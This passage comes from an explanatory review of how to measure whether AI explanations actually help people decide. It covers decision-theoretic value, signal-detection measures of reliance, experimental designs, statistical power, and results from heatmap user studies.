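The researcher also needs to know how often each signal occurs with each state. Many tasks fit this scheme. In forward simulation, for instance, the state is the model's output, the action is a guess at that output, and the utility is 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

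In Guo and colleagues' main example, a biopsy that finds disease scores 1 and a biopsy that finds none scores 0. Doing no biopsy scores 0.5 either way, because nobody learns whether the patient is ill. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that half the patients have a 0.7 chance of disease and the other half a 0.1 chance, and that a careful reading of the X-ray and records shows which half a patient belongs to.

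Without any information about individual patients, a doctor has to treat them all alike. The average chance of disease is 0.4, so a biopsy for everyone scores 0.4 and a biopsy for no one scores 0.5. The best possible score is therefore 0.5. With the patients' features, the best policy is to do a biopsy on the high-risk half, for an average of 0.7, and none on the low-risk half, for 0.5. The overall score is then

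½ × 0.7 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.6

Guo and colleagues call the difference between these two scores the theoretic value of explanation. It measures how much there is to gain from telling patients apart, so it doesn't depend on any particular explanation. Suppose also that real doctors average 0.53 with the features and the model's output, and 0.54 with an explanation as well.

| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
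|---|---|---|
| Theoretic value | 0.60 − 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Behavioural value of the explanation | 0.54 − 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Still unclaimed with the explanation | 0.60 − 0.54 | 0.06 |

The behavioural value is the average score with the explanation minus the average score without it. It measures the explanation's usefulness in units of the utility. The explanation raised the doctors' average score by 0.01, which is a seventh of the 0.07 they could have gained. The gain should be compared with that 0.07 rather than with the full scale from 0 to 1.

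Another quantity, the human-complementary value, measures how much of the information in the features is missing from the doctors' decisions. It is 0.6 minus the best score an ideal reasoner could get from seeing only those decisions. If the doctors biopsy 70% of high-risk patients and 20% of low-risk ones, they score 0.53 and the ideal reasoner can't improve on that, so the human-complementary value is 0.07.

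The human-complementary value isn't always the same as how much the doctors could improve. A doctor who ordered biopsies for the whole low-risk half of patients and nobody in the high-risk half would score 0.3, but an ideal reasoner who saw those decisions would reverse them and score 0.6. The doctor could gain 0.3, but the human-complementary value is zero because it measures missing information, and this doctor has the information but misuses it.

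Guo and colleagues also ran the biopsy example on hospital data, with heart problems as the disease and chest X-rays among the features. The theoretic value was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score. The human-complementary value was about the same, so the "human" decisions contained hardly any of the useful information. But those decisions came from a rule applied to radiologists' reports, so they may not reflect what doctors would decide.

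These figures depend on the choice of utility and on how one estimates what an ideal reasoner could learn from complicated inputs. If doing no biopsy scored 0.05 instead of 0.5, the best policy would be a biopsy for everyone, with or without the features. The theoretic value would then be zero, and nobody could expect an explanation to help doctors choose. Estimation is difficult because every X-ray is unique, so in a naive calculation each image would perfectly predict that patient's condition. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on fresh data, but a different grouping could give a different estimate.

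The framework lets researchers estimate much of this before they test an explanation on anyone. If people already use nearly all the information in a case, researchers can expect a null result. Guo and colleagues make this argument about one of two past studies they re-analysed.

### Why an ideal reasoner gains nothing

Guo and colleagues' Proposition 1 states that an explanation computed only from the input and the output is worthless to an ideal reasoner who already has both. In symbols, with R for the best average score that a set of signals allows, X for the features, Ŷ for the model's output and Z for the explanation,

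R(X, Ŷ, Z) = R(X, Ŷ)

A given input and output always produce the same explanation, so an ideal reasoner who has both can work out the explanation without seeing it. Seeing it therefore can't change the probability the reasoner assigns to disease, so the best action and the expected score also stay the same. By the same reasoning, even the model's output doesn't help an ideal reasoner who has everything the model used.

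A SHAP table for the biopsy model, for example, is calculated from the patient's data and the model, so it contains no new facts about the patient. If the table helps a doctor, that must be because the doctor was not making full use of the X-ray and records.

Guo and colleagues describe two ways an explanation can improve people's decisions. Some people misread the evidence, perhaps because a sign is faint or there are too many measurements to weigh up. An explanation can help them if it is easier to read than the raw data. Others read the evidence correctly but choose badly, for example because they are short of time. An explanation may help them judge whether the model is right, so that they know when to adopt its answer. In both cases people need some knowledge of their own. Someone who knows nothing about X-rays or about the model cannot judge whether a highlighted patch of lung is a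 good reason for the model's answer.

The proposition also requires that the person has the model's input. If a bank's model uses thousands of records that the loan officer never sees, an explanation that mentions a missed payment gives the officer a new fact, and even an ideal reasoner could benefit from it.

### When the question is about the model

The proof assumes that the model is fixed and that the unknown state is a fact about the patient. The situation is different when the person wants to learn about the model itself, like the students who had to decide whether a classifier could really tell huskies from wolves.

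Suppose one classifier relies on the animal and another relies on the snow, and someone has to say which of them labelled a photograph of a wolf on snow as "wolf". Both classifiers would give that label, so even an ideal reasoner who has the photograph and the label can only guess, with an expected score of 0.5. A faithful heatmap would highlight the animal for the first classifier and the snow for the second, which would raise the reasoner's score to 1.

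The proposition is correct, but its condition doesn't hold here. The heatmap depends on the photograph, the label and the classifier, and the person doesn't know the classifier.

One of Guo and colleagues' own examples is of this kind. They trained one language model on toxic comments and another on harmless ones. The task was to tell from a piece of generated text whether the model that wrote it had been trained on toxic comments. The explanations came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate patterns. The simulated reader, another language model, gained nothing from seeing the single most important pattern, but gained 4 percentage points from seeing five. Elsewhere, Guo and colleagues count such explanations as determined by the input and output. That is true for one known model, but in this task the patterns can differ between the two models even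 when the text is the same.

So Proposition 1 is a good reason to look for human limits when an explanation helps someone decide about a patient or a loan, but it doesn't cast doubt on whether explanations can give new information to people who inspect models for faults.

### Better judgement or more acceptance

A rise in the average score doesn't show how people's behaviour changed. An explanation may help them tell right advice from wrong, or it may just make them more willing to accept advice, whether right or wrong. Signal detection theory separates these two effects.

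The hit rate is how often people follow the model when it is right, and the false-alarm rate is how often they follow it when it is wrong. The z-score converts each rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, use the standard formulas:

sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

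response bias: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Sensitivity is the ability to tell right advice from wrong. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes it as the distance, in standard deviations, between two bell curves, one for signal and one for noise. At zero sensitivity, people follow wrong advice as often as right advice. Response bias is the general tendency to accept or reject advice. It is negative when people lean towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

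The table below gives an invented example of yes/no decisions where the person at first disagreed with the model. The last two columns show how many final decisions are right if the model is right in 75% or in 25% of these disagreements.

| What people see | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c | Correct (75%) | Correct (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output only | 70% | 40% | 0.78 | −0.14 | 67.5% | 62.5% |
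| Output and a persuasive explanation | 85% | 60% | 0.78 | −0.64 | 73.8% | 51.3% |
| Output and an informative explanation | 80% | 30% | 1.37 | −0.16 | 77.5% | 72.5% |

With the better model, both explanations improve decisions, so both would appear useful in an experiment that measured only accuracy. But the persuasive explanation leads people to accept more advice without improving their judgement, which helps because most of the advice is good. With the worse model, accepting more advice lowers their accuracy by 11 percentage points, while the informative explanation still helps.

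Accepting more of an AI's advice can improve people's decisions. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and fake reviews. When people disagreed with the AI, they adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and about 20% of those where it was wrong. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take any. Since the AI was right in most of the disagreements, an explanation that merely persuaded people to accept its advice more often would often have improved their decisions.

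Four of these datasets also included people who saw explanations, in 16 conditions. Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in how the explanations affected people's discernment or their willingness to take advice.

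## Experiments that can separate quality from usefulness

Berger and colleagues may have found no clear pattern because the explanations were poor, because people had little to gain from them, or because the experiments were too small to show a gain. A researcher has to rule out these possibilities before concluding that good explanations didn't help.

In an invented task, tomato growers photograph leaves, and a model labels each leaf "blight" or "no blight" with 70% accuracy. The growers then decide which plants to pull up. Those who see only the label judge 60% of the leaves correctly. Others also see an explanation, either a highlighted copy of the photograph or a short paragraph. The explanations have excellent quality scores, but the growers who see them also judge 60% of the leaves correctly.

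It is tempting to conclude that an explanation can be good without being useful. That follows only if five things are true:

1. The score measures the quality it is supposed to measure.
2. The explanations that people saw had high scores.
3. The task left room for improvement.
4. The experiment would have detected an improvement.
5. The people in the experiment resemble those who will act on the model's output.

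Someone could object that the score in any of these experiments measures the wrong thing, or a different kind of quality from the one that matters. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) had three radiologists rate explanations of chest X-ray findings for clinical correctness, which they distinguish from both faithfulness and plausibility. A written explanation can be medically right about an X-ray and still misdescribe how the model reached its finding, so even if such explanations didn't help doctors, faithful ones might.

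Experiments sometimes rely on quality scores for explanations other than the ones they test. Lukassen and colleagues generated 120 new narratives for their experiments on energy forecasts, using a method that had scored well in their earlier study, and relied on the earlier ratings. Those ratings covered three different weeks, while the new narratives cover 60, so some of the 120 could be much worse than the average rating suggests.

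The task may leave no room for improvement if the leaves are so obviously diseased that everyone can tell, or so ambiguous that nobody can. If only a few growers took part, an explanation could have helped a lot without the researchers noticing.

The participants may also differ from the people who would use the model. Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, because they seemed most likely to benefit from the tool. Lukassen and colleagues used language models as readers, which is much cheaper but does not show how people would have responded.

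Even suitable participants may not know enough about the task. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can blame people for poor decisions only if those people had the information to work out the best one. The growers would need to know, for example, how common blight is and whether losing a healthy plant is worse than keeping a sick one. Real growers have some idea of this, but online participants would have to guess. Of 39 studies with conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

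If all five premises hold, the growers' experiment still supports only the weakest of the three readings, that quality is not sufficient for usefulness.

### What each design can show

| Design | Held fixed | Varied | Reading it can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggling | Leaf and label | Whether there is an explanation | Not sufficient |
| Swapping | Leaf and label | Whether the explanation is good or bad | Not correlated, or opposed |
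| Placebo | Leaf, label and style of the text | Whether the text is about this leaf | Not sufficient; with real and placebo texts compared, not correlated |
| Graded faithfulness | Leaf, label and look of the highlights | How much of the highlighting is in the right place | Not correlated, or opposed |
| Staged reveal | Leaf, label and grower | How much the grower has seen so far | Not sufficient |
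| Correlation | Only the task | Nothing; ratings and performance differ by themselves | Not correlated, or opposed, but only weakly |

The simplest design is to turn a high-quality explanation on and off. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) compares people who had no AI, people who saw its prediction, and people who saw the prediction with an explanation. The prediction-only group lets researchers tell whether an improvement came from the explanation or the prediction. Kayser and colleagues instead put every participant through all the conditions, with 20 X-rays in each. This removes differences in skill between groups, but an opinion formed in one condition could carry over to the next, so they randomised the order and told participants that each condition used a different AI.

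Swapping explanations is harder to get right. If some growers see a good model's labels and explanations and others see a bad model's, the first group gets better labels as well as better explanations. Chu and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same model's age estimates with good, misleading or random heatmaps. If growers do equally well with good and bad explanations, and the experiment is large enough, that is evidence that quality and usefulness are uncorrelated. If they do better with the bad explanations, quality and usefulness are opposed.

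Experiments that compare explanations from different models need to match more than the models' accuracy. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared written explanations from one model with heatmaps from another, on visual puzzles chosen so that each model got six out of ten right. The models may still have made different kinds of mistakes, some easier to spot than others, so a difference between the two groups of participants might not have come from the explanations.

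An average can also hide opposite effects, because a persuasive explanation may make growers more willing to accept both right and wrong labels. Kayser and colleagues chose their X-rays so that both right and wrong advice came with explanations ranging from poor to good, which let them examine these cases separately.

### Placebos

If growers who get a paragraph do better or feel surer than growers who don't, the cause may be having a paragraph at all, whatever it contains. A placebo tests for this. Some growers get a paragraph that the same language model wrote about a different leaf, so the tone and fluency are similar but the content doesn't fit. Lukassen and colleagues made their placebos by shuffling their narratives so that none stayed with its own week. If real and placebo paragraphs have the same effect, the content probably didn't produce it.

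A paragraph about another leaf can still affect growers' decisions, though. If it mentions dark rings and this leaf has none, a careful grower may trust the label less, and a careless one may be misled. Growers might then do better with the real paragraph than with the placebo even if the real one is no better than the label alone. The experiment therefore also needs a label-only group, and preferably a third text with no information, such as "the model chose this label because of patterns in its training data".

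Heatmaps can also be tested against a placebo, such as random highlighting. Guo and colleagues re-analysed an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Highlighting the words LIME picked raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, while highlighting random words raised it by 7. Without the random highlights, readers might have credited the whole gain to LIME's choice of words. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, recommends including random explanations when comparing methods, but according to *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), very few researchers use placebos.

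### Faithfulness in steps

Developers compete over fairly small differences in faithfulness, and a placebo can't test whether those differences matter. A researcher can test this by shifting the highlights sideways, so that 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area lies on the spots that determine the label. Baer and colleagues did this with simulated curves instead of leaves, and kept the colours and smoothness the same at every level. Researchers can then see whether people do steadily better as faithfulness rises or stop improving at some point.

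Comparing existing heatmap methods is easier but less informative, because the methods also differ in appearance. One may mark a few sharp spots and another a large blur. If growers do better with the spots, that might be because the spots are easier to read. Baer and colleagues add that the methods in earlier comparisons often had similar faithfulness scores, so there may have been little difference for people to benefit from.

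The graded design requires knowing exactly what the model relies on, so Baer and colleagues created both the data and the model. Their model was always right, so a faithful highlight showed people both the reason for the model's answer and the evidence for the true answer. If a model judged blight by the colour of the soil, a faithful highlight would mark the soil, but the evidence for the true answer would be elsewhere. Baer and colleagues also had no group without highlights, so they couldn't tell whether badly placed highlights were useless or worse than none.

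### Revealing one thing at a time

In a staged reveal, a grower first judges the leaf alone, then can revise the answer after seeing the label and again after seeing the explanation. The change at the last step estimates what the explanation added for that grower. Cohen and colleagues used this design with 27 people.

Asking growers for an answer first may make them less willing to change it than if they had seen everything at once. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, collected people's own judgements in a separate phase before showing them any advice, which may reduce this effect. A third look at the leaf might also improve the answer on its own, so some growers should get a third look without an explanation.

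Many of the trials may also reveal little. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) points out that researchers can only really test an explanation's content when the AI disagrees with the person's first choice. If a grower and the model already agree on 14 of 20 leaves, only the other six are much use for this.

### Correlating ratings with performance

Researchers who have collected both ratings and performance can check whether the two are correlated. They can compare growers to see whether those who rate the explanations highly also judge more leaves correctly. Such a correlation might arise just because experienced growers follow explanations more easily and also know more about blight.

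Comparing across methods means checking whether those with higher average ratings bring larger gains. A developer choosing between methods needs to know this, but there are rarely more than a handful to compare. With five methods, a correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant.

The two correlations can have opposite signs. For example, experienced growers might give every method a higher rating, while growers in general get the least help from the methods they like best. Kayser and colleagues asked participants after each X-ray how useful the explanation had been, so we can also compare different cases for the same person.

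### Explanations that give away the answer

In forward simulation, growers see a leaf and an explanation and predict the label. If the written explanation mentions "dark rings typical of blight", they can read off the answer without learning anything about how the model works. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They estimate that human-written explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in a set of common-sense questions and 97% of the time in a set of questions about how pairs of sentences relate. They don't consider leakage a fault in the explanations, but it makes the reader's accuracy hard to interpret.

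To adjust for it, they first subtract the reader's accuracy without the explanation. They then sort the explanations by whether the reader can predict the output from the explanation alone, without seeing the input, and give the two groups equal weight:

adjusted score = ½ × (average gain from leaking explanations + average gain from non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 80 of 100 paragraphs leak and raise growers' accuracy from 60% to 95%, while the other 20 lower it from 60% to 55%. The ordinary average gain is 27 points, but the adjusted score, which weights the two groups equally, is (35 − 5)/2 = 15 points.

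Explanations can leak the answer even when the class names are hidden. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) used language models as readers on tasks such as identifying someone's profession from a short biography. They replaced the professions with labels like "Class 0" and compared several methods that explain a classifier through concepts. All of them did worse than an explanation that gave only the real name of the class and nothing about how the classifier worked. A reader who knew that Class 0 meant "surgeon" could sort the biographies without further help. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a baseline, to show how high a score leakage alone can produce.

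Leakage also limits which groups researchers can compare. Lukassen and colleagues' narratives restate the SHAP table and the model's past error rates, so readers given only the narrative would still have got much of that information. The researchers therefore compared readers who had both the data and the narrative with readers who had only the data. This fairly tests whether prose adds anything to a table, but a householder who would never read the table might still benefit from the prose.

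### Tasks that people can do without help

When Poché and colleagues showed readers the professions, the readers could often do the task themselves. One method described dentists with words such as "D.D.S., Dentistry, teeth". Another only indicated that words such as "Scholarship, Ph.D., Professor" counted against the label. Both methods had the same average score, 71%, on biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons. A reader who already knows what dentists do hardly needs either description, so the equal scores don't show that quality is unimportant. Poché and colleagues suggest using more cases where the model is wrong, because doing the task well is then a poor way to predict the model's answers.

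In an experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, four kinds of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Guo and colleagues found that there was little room for improvement, because the explanations contained almost no useful information that people weren't already using. The researchers could have discovered this by first testing a few people without explanations.

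Whether an explanation looks useful can depend on how hard the task is. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022), people solved mazes with an AI's suggestions, and some of them saw the AI's path highlighted. The highlighting reduced over-reliance on the AI in hard mazes, but the researchers found no difference in easy or medium ones. Because a single test may contain both easy and hard questions, *Explainability in Focus* (Stumpf, Teso and Daly) recommends analysing people's performance on individual questions instead of adding up their correct answers.

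### Why "no significant difference" doesn't mean "no difference"

Imagine that the leaves are hard enough, and that 200 growers in each group judge one leaf each. If both groups are right about 60% of the time, the difference is zero, but that is only an estimate. With n independent decisions per group and an accuracy of about p, the 95% interval extends this far on either side of the estimate:

1.96 × √(2p(1 − p)/n)

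For p = 0.6 and n = 200, the interval extends 0.096, or about 10 percentage points, either way. The explanation could have raised growers' accuracy by almost 10 points or lowered it by as much. Narrowing the interval to 3 points either way takes about 2,050 decisions per group.

Statistical power is the chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If the explanation really raised accuracy from 60% to 65%, an experiment with 200 decisions per group would find a significant difference only about 18% of the time. For an 80% chance, the researchers would need about 1,470 decisions per group.

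Real experiments are often this small. In one of Cohen and colleagues' comparisons, 20 people per condition each solved ten puzzles, giving 200 decisions per condition. Four groups saw the AI's answer, three of them with extra information. Their accuracies ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences between any two groups. The experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 10 percentage points between two of these groups.

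Ten answers from one person also contain less information than ten answers from ten people, because someone who is good at puzzles will tend to get most of them right. If any two of a person's answers have a correlation of 0.1, then 200 answers from 20 people contain about as much information as 105 independent answers. Chu and colleagues calculated that they needed 546 guesses per group to detect a one-year difference in accuracy. They collected about 828, which gave them a 93% chance of detecting it. But the guesses came from about 83 people, so the real chance may have been somewhat lower.

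*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) found that only 26 of 220 papers justified their sample size, and those papers tended to have larger samples. The sample size needed depends on the task. *OpenHEXAI* (2024) uses results from six experimental conditions to estimate that detecting a difference in accuracy would take a sample of 154 on one dataset and 22,395 on another.

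Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), Shymanski, Brue and Sen compared placebo explanations with actionable ones. They found no significant difference in satisfaction and took this as support for one of their hypotheses. Their other main result doesn't have this problem, because people who got the actionable explanations scored significantly higher on puzzles.

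*Replication of "null results"* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2023) examined a cancer-biology project that repeated 15 experiments with null results. The project counted 11 as successfully replicated because neither the original nor the repeat was significant. By that rule, anyone can replicate a null result by making the second experiment small enough. When Pawel and colleagues tested directly for the absence of an effect, only 4 of the 15 pairs passed, even with a generous definition of "absence".

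They used an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, and runs two one-sided tests to rule out larger effects in either direction. At the usual 5% threshold, both tests succeed if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. Suppose a gain of less than 5 points wouldn't be worth the growers' reading time. With 200 decisions per group, the 90% interval extends 8 points either way, so the experiment couldn't show equivalence even if the groups tied exactly.

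A non-inferiority test rules out a difference in only one direction. It would suit someone who wanted to replace the growers' paragraph with a single line and only needed to know that the line wasn't much worse. Baer and colleagues paired such a test with an ordinary test for a difference, using a margin of 10 points, or two extra errors in 20 trials. Together, the two tests have four possible outcomes. The table applies the same idea to gains in the growers' accuracy, with a margin of 5 points.

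| Decisions per group | Observed gain | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | +1 | −7.1 to +9.1 | Inconclusive |
| 2,050 | +1 | −1.5 to +3.5 | No gain large enough to matter |
| 2,050 | +4 | +1.5 to +6.5 | A gain, possibly large enough to matter |
| 8,000 | +2 | +0.7 to +3.3 | A gain, but too small to matter |

The observed gain is the same in the first two rows, but only the larger experiment supports the claim that the explanation doesn't help.

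The conclusion also depends on the margin. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) tests whether people value an explanation more when a hiring AI makes more mistakes. As the error rate rose from 10% to 30%, the explanation's effect on their choices grew by 1 percentage point, with a 90% interval from −1.1 to 3.04. This counts as no change with a margin of 5 points, but not with a margin of 3. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises researchers to declare the margin before running the experiment.

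Lukassen and colleagues used a Bayesian alternative, which gives a probability for each possible size of the effect. They treated changes of up to about 5 points from a starting accuracy of 40% as practically no effect. To conclude that a narrative made no difference, they required at least 95% of the probability to fall within that range.

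## Image heatmaps and people's own judgements

### Good, misleading and random heatmaps

The age-guessing experiment by Chu and colleagues is an early and unusually clean example of the swapping design. They recruited 1,058 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and paid the best guessers double. All the estimates participants saw came from the same model, so the researchers could make the heatmaps worse without making the estimates less accurate.

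One group saw that model's heatmaps. Another saw heatmaps from a second model, which the researchers had trained on photographs edited so that the background's brightness depended on the person's age. These heatmaps often coloured the wall as well as the face. A third group saw random blobs near the edge of the picture, drawn without reference to the photograph.

| What participants saw | Mean error (years) | 95% interval | Reasonableness (1–7) |
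|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | 9.4–10.5 | |
| Model's estimate | 8.4 | 7.8–9.0 | |
| Estimate and the model's own heatmap | 8.0 | 7.5–8.5 | 5.37 |
| Estimate and the background model's heatmap | 8.5 | 8.0–9.1 | 5.05 |
| Estimate and a random heatmap | 8.7 | 8.1–9.2 | 4.71 |

The errors are large because the photographs were spread evenly across ages, and older people's ages are hard to judge from their faces. The model alone was off by 8.5 years.

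Seeing the model's estimate reduced people's average error by 1.6 years. Adding the model's own heatmap reduced it by another 0.4, to 8.0 years, but this further reduction could easily be chance. Going by the published intervals, the heatmap's true effect could be anything from increasing the error by about 0.4 years to reducing it by 1.2. Another group saw no heatmap but was told that the estimates came from "Pat", a fallible AI teammate shown with a picture of a robot. Their average error was also 8.0 years, so even if the 0.4-year improvement is real, it need not have come from anything the heatmap showed.

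The comparison between good and bad heatmaps doesn't clearly show whether quality matters. None of the differences between heatmaps was significant, but people's errors increased as heatmap quality fell, as one would expect if quality mattered. Errors were 0.7 years larger with random heatmaps than with the model's own, with a rough interval from about zero to 1.4 years. That gap is almost half the improvement people got from seeing the model's estimate.

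Results from two extra groups cast doubt on that trend. These participants saw the faulty heatmaps but weren't told how accurate the model was. They were off by 8.2 years with the background model's heatmaps and 8.0 with the random ones, about as accurate as anyone in the experiment. Chu and colleagues had expected bad heatmaps to matter more when people had to judge the model for themselves. If random heatmaps added most of a year to people's errors, the increase should have appeared here too.

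The researchers also measured trust, as the distance between a person's guess and the model's estimate. They didn't find a sizeable effect of heatmaps on trust, but they couldn't rule one out. Compared with seeing no heatmap, seeing the model's own heatmaps could have moved people's guesses up to 1.08 years closer to the estimate, and seeing random ones could have moved them up to 1.48 years further away. Those limits are 30 to 40% of the baseline distance.

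Heatmaps that had nothing to do with the face still scored 4.71 out of 7 for reasonableness, above the middle of the scale. Participants rated reasonableness and ease of understanding in a single question, and a highlighted patch of background is arguably easy to understand. But comments suggest that some people noticed the fault and went along with the model anyway. One participant in the random group wrote that the model "did a poor job recognizing face or features", but accepted its guesses because the ages sounded mostly right.

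In this task, a heatmap that was faithful and that people rated as fairly reasonable brought no detectable gain. This supports the weakest reading, that quality is not sufficient for usefulness. The results are also compatible with quality and usefulness being uncorrelated, but they can't establish that. Participants' only training in reading the heatmaps was a short guide. Chu and colleagues concede that more training might have changed the results, though they cite earlier work on another task where longer training didn't help once people could see the model's predictions.

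### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues tested whether people can use an explanation to tell if a classifier is right, a more clear-cut judgement than guessing an age. They ran 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in all, mostly using photographs of birds. They left out the species names so that nobody could answer from knowledge of birds.

They tested two kinds of heatmap and two kinds of prototype explanation. GradCAM, the most widely used heatmap method, highlights the broad regions of the picture that raised the score for a class. BagNet is a classifier that scores small patches separately and adds up the scores, so its heatmap shows the actual calculation. The prototype models, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, compare parts of the photograph with patches from their training images, such as one wing with another.

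In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible species and picked the correct one, so guessing would score 25%. The table gives the results for birds, including people's sensitivity (d′), calculated from the average rates.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | d′ | Distinction, model right | Distinction, model wrong |
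|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 | 33.8% | not tested |

People believed most predictions, including most of the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues summarize accuracy on the distinction task as about 40%, but results ranged from chance to 71%.

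The task itself partly explains the low scores when the model was wrong. BagNet chooses the class whose heatmap contains the most evidence, so someone who read the heatmaps perfectly and picked the strongest would always choose the model's answer, and score zero whenever the model was wrong. To do better, people would have to notice that the evidence was bad, which is hard for anyone who doesn't know birds.

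BagNet's heatmaps are faithful by construction, but when the model was right, people chose the correct bird far more often with GradCAM. On the agreement task, people did better with BagNet. These comparisons involve different classifiers, so they can't isolate the effect of faithfulness, but they give no sign that faithful heatmaps are reliably more informative.

ProtoTree's similarity scores for pairs of image patches had a correlation of only 0.06 with people's ratings of the same pairs. An explanation that amounts to "this looks like that" won't persuade someone who can't see the resemblance. The researchers had heavily simplified both prototype models. Volunteers in pilot tests found the full version of ProtoTree overwhelming, so participants were shown the model's earlier decisions and had to make only the last two themselves.

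*HIVE* had no prediction-only condition. Without species names, a prediction alone would have given people no information, so Kim and colleagues compared the results with guessing. This comparison measured whether the explanations contained anything people could use, which is an easier test to pass than whether the explanations added anything to the prediction.

After participants learned their scores at the end, they rated their understanding of the method slightly lower. They then said how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to prefer it. The average was 6.2 percentage points for identifying birds, 8.2 for a grocery checkout and 10.9 for a self-driving car. The choice was hypothetical, but people who had just learned how little the explanations helped them still said they would give up a good deal of accuracy to keep them.

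### Heatmaps against similar examples

An earlier experiment included the prediction-only comparison that *HIVE* lacked. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 lay people photographs, each with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked whether the label was right. About half the participants judged everyday objects and animals from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and the rest judged breeds of dog. Some participants saw only the photograph, label and confidence, while others also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training photographs with the same label.

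Two of the three kinds of heatmap, GradCAM and extremal perturbation, explain the classifier. Extremal perturbation searches for the small area that best preserves the classifier's confidence. The third kind came from a separate network that marks whatever stands out in a picture. It uses no information about the classifier, which makes it a good placebo.

| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
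|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| GradCAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heatmap that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the real heatmaps did no better than the placebo. On dog images, extremal perturbation did significantly worse than both the placebo and no heatmap. This is the closest these experiments come to evidence that explanation quality can reduce usefulness, but GradCAM, which also explains the classifier, showed no such harm.

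These results depend heavily on the mix of photographs. Two-thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because the researchers had altered the photographs slightly to fool the classifier. Anyone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on dogs. Nguyen and colleagues found that most explanations made people accept more labels, which tends to lower accuracy when most labels are wrong.

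They also estimated the scores for unaltered photographs if right and wrong labels occurred as often as they normally do. On ImageNet, people who saw only the classifier's confidence would score 84.8%, and those with the best heatmap 88.8%. At least part of this gain must have come from something other than an account of the classifier's reasons, because the placebo heatmap helped too. People with any of the three kinds of heatmap, including the placebo, beat the classifier's own confidence rule by roughly 6 to 8 points, compared with 4 for people without heatmaps. On dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the confidence rule, which scored 81.1%, while those shown similar photographs reached 82.9%.

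Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether automatic scores could predict people's accuracy on the same photographs. They used three common scores, all of which check whether a heatmap falls inside a box that a person has drawn around the object. The highest correlation was 0.22, for GradCAM on ImageNet. GradCAM's other correlations were 0.15 and 0.21, and those for the other methods lay between −0.12 and 0.07. Kim and colleagues later found much the same with GradCAM and similar scores.

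This is direct evidence that one narrow kind of quality, plausibility, barely correlates with usefulness. The scores measure plausibility because a box around the object records where a person thinks the classifier should look. The comparison also covered only photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly, so a heatmap could help only by stopping people from rejecting a right answer.

### Newer experiments

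These three experiments showed a gap, but they and their classifiers are several years old. Recent work mostly repeats the finding on a smaller scale.

In the staged-reveal experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 master's students tried to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. They got 37.0% right by themselves, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation, which was either a heatmap or a paragraph. Their average confidence hardly changed after the AI's answer, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 after the explanation.

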